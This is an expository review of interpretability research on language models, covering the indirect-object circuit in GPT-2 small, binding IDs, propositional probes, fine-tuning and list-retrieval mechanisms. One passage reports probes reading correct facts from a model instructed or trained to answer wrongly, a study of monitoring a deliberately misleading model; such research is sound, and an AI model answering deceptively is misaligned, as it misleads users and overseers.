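The S-inhibition heads feed into the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched this path for all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal that normally reduces attention to the first "John" could carry the name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears, or the position, so that they attend less to that position whatever word is there.

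To find out, they built sentences in which only one of these had changed and swapped in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences. These are the resulting logit differences, where a positive number favours Mary and a negative one favours John:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
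| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name signal is the original, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name signal.

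Reversing two variables made the model choose John almost as firmly as it had chosen Mary, as expected from the description. This is the best evidence in the study for an abstract causal structure. The result also corrects the three-step summary, because the model mostly suppresses a position where the repeated name stood, rather than the name itself. That position seems to be measured from the second "John", since adding text at the front of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged.

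Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads and confirmed that the position signal comes from these heads. Changing the position caused at least 88% of the drop they had seen with the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8%.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that appear to write the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the right name. They chose the eight with the largest effects as backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend to both names equally, and two attend mainly to John. After the ablation, one negative name mover lowered the logit difference by less than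 before, and the other raised it.

Someone who had only ablated the name movers and looked at the output would have concluded that they hardly matter. This problem affects any study that ranks components by how much damage their removal does, because the rest of the network has already responded to the removal when the damage is measured. For the same reason, a circuit can leave out working parts and still look adequate.

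Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, but dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the negative name movers lower the logit of a token the model already predicts. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less, which partly offsets the removal. The same study found weaker versions of this behaviour in models trained without dropout.

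Some of the recovery may come from the model's final normalization step rather than from other heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left.

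Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over in the first place. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much a later component contributed to the output. A straight line described many of these contributions:

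contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the later component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the contribution rises steadily as the earlier signal weakens, and no backup switches on at any point. In that case, the component was already counteracting the signal that ablation removed. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach fit such a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

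This account is simpler than one in which some heads serve as spares in case others fail, but it doesn't fit three of the ten heads. Most of the evidence also comes from a different task, in which four larger models judged whether statements were true. In those models, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, so the importance of rescaling may depend on the model or the kind of intervention.

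### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three tests for the circuit. All three ablate heads by replacing their output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes information about which name.

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

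The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that each produce the right answer, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit is perfectly faithful, but it describes half of the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires the circuit C and the full model M to stay alike when the same heads K are removed from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in C

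where F is the average logit difference. There are far too many possible sets K to try them all. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. It failed when they searched for damaging sets by adding one head after another. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

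Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But removing random heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. To test each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make the logit difference depend on that head. All 26 passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference, but this is a low threshold. Two of the backup heads passed by changing the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after most of the other heads that write names had been removed.

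The three-step description also predicts a weakness. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, mentioning Mary twice should cause more errors. Adding an unrelated sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. The description correctly predicts that errors increase, but not by how much. Taken literally, it implies that the model would suppress both names and have no answer left, yet the model still chose Mary about three-quarters of the time.

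The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which stay active in all of these tests. Ablating the first MLP layer, or all the later ones together, made the model prefer the wrong name. The 26 heads move information about the names through the sentence, but they can't do the task by themselves.

### Later checks in the same model

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the circuit's faithfulness again in GPT-2 small while changing details that seem harmless. The original figure of 87% came from ablating whole heads, with averages as replacement values, and sparing each circuit head only at its own positions in the sentence. The score moved when they altered any of these choices:

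- Ablating the connections between heads, not the heads themselves, raised it substantially.
- Using activations from a single three-name sentence in place of averages lowered it.
- Ignoring the circuit's positions, so that a head counts as in or out for the whole sentence, lowered it.

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as connections at particular positions, so the fairest test should be to ablate connections position by position. That test gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit typically separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

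The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that computing the percentages first gives substantially higher scores for Wang's circuit.

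The example also shows that an average can hide poor matches, as it does for the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore match it poorly on many individual sentences.

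Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Swapping in the connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the connection isn't part of the circuit. But setting the value to zero destroys information the program needs, so zero ablation counts the connection as part of the circuit. Similarly, a circuit found by zero ablation in GPT-2 small would include whatever determines that a name should come next, while one found by replacing values with averages would leave that out. The 87% applies to the narrower question of how the model chooses between names.

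Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the circuit through stricter statistical tests, and it failed all three:

- The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often across prompts, and they did not.
- With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's, but some relation remained.
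- Every connection should matter more than one added at random, but about 20% of the connections could go with little effect on faithfulness.

The last result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head is needed, since a head can matter even if some of its connections don't. Wang and colleagues' test also let them choose the conditions under which each head would count as needed. Shi and colleagues also found that the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which would be very unlikely if Wang and colleagues had picked an arbitrary part of the network.

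These checks weaken the evidence for the list of components more than the evidence for the algorithm. Which components belong to the circuit depends on the cutoff for backup heads, the kind of ablation and the score. The evidence for the algorithm comes from path patching and from swaps with predicted outcomes, and doesn't depend on the 87%. It shows that the model finds a repeated name, passes on its position and directs the name movers' attention away from it, but only for the kinds of sentences tested. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a circuit discovered on one variant of the IOI prompt often fails on another.

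GPT-2 small therefore contains a readable procedure for choosing between two names in sentences of this form. Five researchers needed a new method and a head-by-head inspection to find it, and they left parts of the inspection unfinished for lack of time. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm would solve it, so we can infer little from their success about how often a similar search would find anything.

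## How do models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

The names circuit in GPT-2 small only has to detect which of two names appears twice. Suppose instead that a text says which country's capital each person lives in. To name Bob's city, a model has to track which country goes with which person. The text has only just introduced these pairings, so the model can't have learned them in training, and they must be somewhere in its activations. Psychologists call tracking such pairings the binding problem.

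A model could solve it by storing the whole fact in one place, for example by recording at the word "Thailand" that this is where Bob lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models usually do something less direct. A cloakroom attendant attaches the same number to a coat and to its ticket, and the number describes neither of them. In the same way, Feng and Steinhardt suggested, a model attaches a shared marker to a person and a country, which they call a binding ID. For the text about Alice and Bob, the mechanism would work like this:

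1. At "Alice", the model stores the name together with ID 0. At "France", it stores the country together with ID 0.
2. At "Bob" and "Thailand", it does the same with ID 1.
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves Bob's ID, which is 1.
4. It then finds the country with ID 1 and outputs that country's capital.

The IDs must not depend on the particular names and countries. The hypothesis also requires that the vectors at these words contribute nothing to the answer except the IDs, which makes the hypothesis testable.

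### Two predictions

The first prediction, factorizability, is that everything that matters about a word is stored at that word and can be replaced separately. For countries, swapping France for Italy changed only the answer about Alice, as predicted. The same should hold for names. Suppose the second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. Carol and Alice are each in the first pair of their text, so both should have ID 0. Replacing Alice's vectors with Carol's should therefore pair Carol with France.

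The results matched this prediction too. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country in the model's activations, the model gave the new country's capital for the new name. When asked about the old name, it assigned about equal probability to each candidate answer. The swaps had to include the token right after each name, because some of the pairing information is stored there.

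Factorizability alone doesn't show that the model uses a marker, because the model could simply pair each person with the nearest country. The second prediction, position independence, rules this out. If the model matches IDs, it should give the same answers when the vectors for the two countries swap positions.

The models' design made this easy to test. The LLaMA and Pythia models use rotary position embeddings, which don't add a token's position to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, just before comparing them:

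score = (R_m q)ᵀ (R_n k)

Here q is the query at position m, k is the key at position n, and R is the rotation. A researcher can change n for one token without changing its vector, so that later tokens attend to it as if it were elsewhere. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other step by step until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the countries. Moving the names changed almost nothing, whereas the answers would have switched if the model had used position to pair names with countries. As the countries moved, the later one gradually became somewhat more likely to be the answer, whichever person the question was about.

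They treat this effect as a bias, because rotary embeddings tend to give nearby tokens more weight. To correct for it, they subtract each country's median log probability across questions before checking which country scores highest. Their accuracy figures include this correction.

They also argue informally that the two properties together imply binding IDs. If researchers can freely exchange the vectors' contents, and the vectors' positions don't matter, then only some matching part of the vectors can carry the pairing. But the experiment moves words only after the model has written the IDs, so it doesn't show how the model chooses them. An ID could simply record whether a pair came first or second in the text.

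### Binding as addition

Feng and Steinhardt then asked what form the IDs take. The simplest possibility is that the model adds a vector for the ID to a vector for the content:

activation at the k-th name = f_E(name) + b_E(k)

activation at the k-th country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

The f terms are content vectors, and the b terms are binding vectors. A name and a country with the same ID may have different binding vectors, as long as the model can match them.

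Nobody can observe b directly, because it always comes mixed with some content. But if the same country could appear in the first pair of one text and the second pair of another, subtracting its two activations would cancel the content and leave the difference between the binding vectors. Averaging over many countries has the same effect:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0) ≈ average of (activation at the second country − activation at the first country)

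Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, and did the same for names. They could then swap the IDs without changing the content. Adding Δ_A(1) to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the one at "Thailand" gives France the second ID and Thailand the first. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' IDs should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers.

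The following scores come from the LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They count an answer as correct if it fits the original text, so a score of zero means that the model always preferred the other person's city:

| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
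| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the added vectors had only damaged the model's memory of the text, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction.

The method also worked when each statement linked a name, a country and a hobby. Accuracy was at most 3% after one exchange and at least 99% after both. In a harder task, the model had to infer which colour Elizabeth likes. The text gave the country she lives in, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan. A LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters got 73% and 79% right for the two people without intervention, and 24–28% after one exchange. A complete exchange would produce roughly this result, since the model already got about a quarter of the questions wrong without intervention. The altered pairing therefore also changed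 the conclusions the model drew from it.

The IDs don't seem to be a fixed set of labels. In a smaller LLaMA model, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two IDs and replaced them with various combinations of binding vectors. Combinations the researchers had never observed in a text also worked as IDs if the two new IDs were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%.

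### Other tasks and other models

If binding IDs are a general tool, vectors estimated on one task should work on another. Feng and Steinhardt took capitals texts with three pairs and subtracted the differences between their IDs, which brought accuracy down to near chance, or 0.33. Then they added back differences estimated from other tasks:

| Source of the binding vectors | Accuracy on capitals |
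|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| Capitals, with all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Nothing added back | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The texts in the second row put everyone in one sentence ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"), so an ID that only marked which sentence a word came from would have failed there. The low score for biographies is less informative, because the method changes the vectors for a single-token attribute and a biography is roughly one sentence long.

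To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt shifted every ID along by one, so that the model should match each person with the next person's country. This worked better in the larger Pythia and LLaMA models, which led them to ask, "Could there be an ultimate representation that these LMs are converging towards?" They speculate that properties of language and of the models might lead to the same core strategies regardless of the exact dataset. All the models they tested were transformers with the same kind of position embedding, so the agreement between two families is fairly weak evidence for such a broad claim.

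A later study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), supports part of this idea and weakens another part. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch, including on a task that pairs entities with attributes. The diversity of the training data determined whether a binding-ID mechanism appeared, while the architecture made no difference. They found a sign of the mechanism even in plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads.

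Their more detailed results come from a different task, in which a network sees a pattern such as A-B-A or A-B-B and must complete another example of it. They changed the network's internal representation of the pattern and counted how often the output switched to match. In networks trained on varied data, it switched in 98% of cases. When each token had always played the same role in training, it almost never switched, although the networks still scored close to 100% on ordinary test examples. Networks can therefore perform equally well with different mechanisms, and convergence may depend on the data more than Feng and Steinhardt guessed.

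### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found the exception in a question-answering task. The prompt lists two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model must answer with the letter for the review's sentiment. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model couldn't do this when the options came before the review, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions.

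Feng and Steinhardt compared this prompt with one where the letters had changed places, so that A was negative and C was positive. Nearly all the answers reversed when they copied from one prompt to the other just the vectors at the end of the word "Negative" ("ative") and at the whitespace after it. Under the binding ID hypothesis, this should not have changed the answers, because "Negative" comes first in both prompts and its vectors should hold the same word and the same ID. Those vectors must therefore contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

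Word order doesn't explain why the two tasks differ. The model has already read the letter when it reaches the option, so storing the letter there makes sense, but it has also already read "Alice" when it reaches "France". This leaves a gap in the account as an abstract causal structure. Researchers can use the account to predict what happens when they swap IDs, but not which tasks use IDs.

### Reading the pairings out of the model

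Feng and Steinhardt's main evidence comes from 2023 models and templated texts with two or three entity-attribute pairs. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried the idea on more natural text in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. If a model marks which words belong together, researchers should be able to list the facts it has taken from a text without asking it any questions. Their probes do this for short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

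The probes first use simple classifiers to recognise names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations of Tulu-2-13B. They then have to match each attribute to a person, which requires knowing which directions in the residual stream carry the IDs. The earlier method gave only the differences between a few IDs, so Feng and colleagues developed another way to find these directions:

1. Take a text about two people and move their IDs to the midpoint between them, by adding half of the difference to one and subtracting half from the other. The model can no longer tell the pairs apart, and it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5.
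2. Shift the first name's activation by a vector x and the first country's by a vector y, and shift the second pair by the same amounts in the opposite direction.
3. Measure the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). It should rise above 0.5 only if x and y match as markers.

They don't try every x and y. They compute the matrix of second derivatives, which shows how strongly each direction at the name combines with each direction at the country to restore the pairing:

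H = ∇_x ∇_y F(x, y)

A singular value decomposition of H then ranks the directions by strength. The strongest 50, out of 5,120, were enough to carry the pairing. The probes match words by comparing their activations z_s and z_t along these directions:

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

The columns of U are the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. A high d means the two words probably belong together.

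Swapping only these 50 coordinates between two names also swapped the countries the model assigned to them. The swap worked for a third person too, although H came from texts about only two people. Distributed alignment search, also trained on two-person texts, found directions that could swap the first and second person but not the second and third. This suggests that it overfitted its training texts, while the derivative method found something closer to the general mechanism.

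Feng and colleagues built the probes using template sentences, then tested them on short stories written by GPT-3.5 and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. A text counts as exactly right if the list contains all six facts and no others. Overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the list and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either:

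| Text | Exactly right: probes | Exactly right: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short story | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, with "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

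On ordinary text, asking the model works at least as well as probing it. The probes are more useful when the model's answers are deliberately wrong, since the activations still contain most of the correct pairings. This isn't surprising when the model is told to answer the opposite, because it has to work out the right answer first. The last row is more interesting because nothing in the prompt indicates that the model will answer wrongly. The probes also showed less gender bias than the model's answers, but still some, which suggests that stereotypes affect the pairing itself as well as the final answer.

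Some of the errors in Spanish come from the classifier for foods, which identified the right set in only 58% of the texts. The pairing step depends on the 50 directions. When random directions replaced them, overlap on the template texts fell from 0.99 to 0.33, about what random pairing would give.

The method has trouble with more people and unusual word orders. With three people in the text, d did not clearly separate the second from the third. Another test introduced Alice and Bob and then continued, "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The probes got both facts right in 44% of these texts. Matching people to countries by order alone would give 0%, and pairing at random would give 25%. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different country for each person raised the score to 76%. Feng and colleagues conclude that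 the directions capture both the actual pairing and the order of the words, so the ID seems to be partly a record of order, a possibility the earlier experiments had left open.

### What fine-tuning changes

The studies above provide little evidence about which components read and write the IDs. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the components used in a similar task. A text lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q"), and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

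LLaMA-7B answered 66% of the questions about boxes correctly, where chance is 14%. Two versions trained further on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%, though arithmetic has no obvious connection to boxes. The study was meant to explain this improvement. The extra training might have built a new mechanism or improved the old one.

Using path patching, the method from the study of the names circuit, they found 90 attention heads in LLaMA-7B and kept the 72 that contributed at least 1% to the circuit's performance. The heads form a chain of four groups:

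- Structure readers, at the earlier mention of the box in question, gather information from that part of the list.
- Position detectors, at the box's label in the final sentence, pick up where the box stood in the list.
- Position transmitters carry this to the last token.
- Value fetchers, also at the last token, attend to the object at that position and copy it.

To find out what the heads pass on, Prakash and colleagues swapped head outputs between texts. For example, one text lists a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z and ends with a question about Box X. Another lists a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C and ends with a question about Box C. If some heads carry the position of the answer, copying their outputs from the second text into the first should produce "cross", the third object in the first list, which is the right answer to neither question. About 70%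 of the position detectors and position transmitters carried position in this sense. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because none of the swaps showed what they do and their name comes only from where they attend.

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Ratio |
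|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a method that trains few weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored 0.01 or less. Like the averages for the names circuit, these scores could hide mismatches on individual questions.

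In Goat-7B, the original circuit alone performs better than the whole of LLaMA-7B, so training improved it. Training also added heads to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, more than twice as many as in the original circuit. These included nearly all the original heads and performed the same roles, so the algorithm had stayed the same.

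To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and copied the outputs of matching heads from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA-7B's performance to the fine-tuned model's level, and copying only the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. The two models must therefore encode this information in compatible ways. This is less surprising for a model and its fine-tuned version than for models trained separately. Prakash and colleagues also note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

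Their finding that models track position probably doesn't contradict the position independence of binding IDs. They seem to use "position" to mean a place in the list, such as third, while Feng and Steinhardt altered the token positions that attention heads use. A model could store "third" as the ID in both members of a pair and then match them without using their token positions. Feng and colleagues describe a similar two-step process in Tulu-2-13B, in which the model retrieves Bob's ID at around layer 15 and uses it to find the matching country at around layer 30. List order may not be the only cue, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes positional, lexical and reflexive ways of retrieving the answer.

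All of these experiments used facts that stay the same throughout the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. Classifiers trained on the last token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. A model might still work out the contents of one box when asked about it, which would require more than looking up a fixed ID.

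The simple account also pairs each word with only one other, but a word can belong to two pairs, as "food" does when Alice prepares it and Bob consumes it. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open-source models struggle to store two such pairings on one token, while frontier models can. The frontier models may combine each person and verb into one vector, keep the two pairings in separate slots on the same token, or move one pairing to a neighbouring token.

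## Does the account of entity binding survive longer texts and larger models?

Feng and Steinhardt moved names and countries to other token positions, and the models still paired them correctly. Researchers later found that the markers record order, so a model stores something like "first" or "second" with each person and each country. These findings seem to conflict, since order in a text is a kind of position.

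Both can be true. A model may number entities in the order they appear, and an entity may keep its number when its position changes later. Feng and Steinhardt in effect changed the positions after the model had numbered the entities.

### Order without token position

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, directly examined what the markers contain. They used the seven-box task from the fine-tuning study, with texts that have openings such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They recorded the residual stream at the box's letter in the final sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by their place in the list, regardless of their letters.

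Dai and colleagues then pushed the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. If the direction carries the marker, one step should produce the second object in the list, two steps the third, and so on. In one text, the objects listed after the coffee were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. Six steps gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. They explain the repeated "map" by noting that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range. Averaged over many texts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place.

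To separate order from token position, they put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves all the boxes to later token positions without changing their order. The value along the direction correlated highly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also padded texts with a repeated clause so that boxes at different places in the order had the same token position, and the direction still separated them.

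In a further test, the text mentioned an apple and a box in different places without saying that one was in the other, and the direction still recorded their order almost as strongly. The direction therefore seems to encode the order in which a text mentions things. A model can use this order to pair them, but finding the direction doesn't show that the model has paired anything.

### Three ways to find the answer

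Order works well as a marker in short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* tests lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers compared order with two alternatives, using a single swap for which each of the three predicts a different answer.

In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves, so the answer is tea. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question there is what Ann loves, so the answer is pie. The researchers ran the model on the original text and replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from the second text. They did this at the last layer before the model fetches its answer, when the vector should contain instructions for where to look:

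| Mechanism | What the swapped vector specifies | Match in the original text | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Joe loves jam | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ann loves ale | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pete loves pie | Pie |

If the swap had no effect, the model would still answer tea.

The lexical mechanism is the one most people would guess. The model reads "Ann" before "ale", so it can store Ann's name in the vector at "ale". To answer a later question about Ann, it can then find the vector that contains her name.

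This can't work in the other direction. Suppose the question is who loves tea. The answer is at "Tim", but "tea" comes later in the text and attention heads can attend only to earlier tokens, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. Instead, the model can store a pointer to Tim at "tea". It then copies this pointer to the word "tea" in the question, and uses it at the last token to retrieve "Tim". The mechanism is called reflexive because the pointer comes from Tim and leads back to Tim.

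The researchers checked this by preventing the word in the question from attending to its own earlier mention and to the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6% when the answer came first in its group, as it should if the model has to collect a pointer from those tokens. When the answer came later, accuracy stayed at 90%, even after they blocked attention from the word in the question to every entity in the list.

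Pie is also the correct answer to the second text, so the swapped vector might simply have contained the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers replaced pie in the second text with cod, which appears nowhere in the original. The model didn't answer cod after the same swap, but it did when the swap was made one layer later. The vector at the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer that needs a matching word in the text, while the vector at the later layer held the word itself.

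The reflexive mechanism may also explain the exception that Feng and Steinhardt called direct binding. In their film-review task, the model has to go from a later word ("Negative") to an earlier one (the letter C), while in the capitals task it goes from an earlier name to a later country. A pointer to the letter, stored at "Negative", would explain their results when they swapped the vectors there. This is a guess, because the ten tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* don't include the film reviews.

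### What changes in a long list

With 20 groups, order almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, the model gave the answer predicted by order only about 20% of the time. Many of its other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model seems to represent the target group's position only roughly. A classifier trained to read a group's position from the activations was also imprecise for middle groups, and became more so as the list got longer.

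The other two mechanisms make up for this. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, relied on the reflexive one when it came first, and used both for answers in between. Both mechanisms favour one group and none of its neighbours. In ordinary use, all three mechanisms point to the same group. The conflict between jam, ale and pie arises only because an experimenter has combined two texts. When a swap made two of the mechanisms agree, models answered reliably.

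The researchers tested nine models on two tasks and found the same pattern in all of them. They tested Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks. Within the Qwen family, order had a stronger effect in larger models.

The researchers turned this pattern into a formula, using the idea of combining several simple causal models into one. For a list of n groups, the formula gives each candidate answer i a score:

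Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The numbers i_P, i_L and i_R identify the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example about Ann. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P/n, so the curve can be wider in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds a bonus to a single group, and the size of the bonus depends on the group's position. Jam therefore gets the value at the peak of the curve, ale and pie each get a lower value from its slope plus a bonus, and tea gets only a value from its tail.

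The formula can predict the result of a new swap because its weights depend only on the groups' positions and which member of the group the question is about.

### How good is a score of 0.95?

To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 swaps for every combination of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20. They averaged the model's output probabilities within each combination, which gave 8,000 average distributions. They used 70% of these for fitting and kept part of the rest for testing.

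They scored the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The following scores are for Gemma-2 2B on a task about musicians, each with a kind of music and an instrument:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with order as a single point | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
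| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order only, as a single point | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for order as a single point and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Order as a single point scores below the uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, and the score drops sharply when the model gives another group more probability. Much of the gap between it and the full formula comes from this. A bell curve alone, which spreads the probability over nearby groups, already reaches 0.69 to 0.84, so order still explains a good deal in long lists if the formula doesn't treat position as exact.

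The 95% agreement reported in the paper's abstract measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, not how often the formula predicts the model's answer. If the model were split evenly between jam and ale, and a formula gave jam a probability of 100%, the similarity would be 0.69, although the formula would be right about only half of the answers. The target distributions are also averages over 150 pairs of texts, so a high score shows that the formula captures typical behaviour. It may still miss the model's behaviour on individual texts, as the average scores for the names circuit did.

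The researchers fitted the formula to only two of the nine models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Swapping activations produces the same pattern in the other seven, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that the formula fits them equally well.

These results come from short, repetitive sentences. To get closer to ordinary text, the researchers varied the wording of each group at random, and this did not change the results in any important way. They also report a test of Gemma-2 2B on the boxes task in which they inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time and 10,000 in total.

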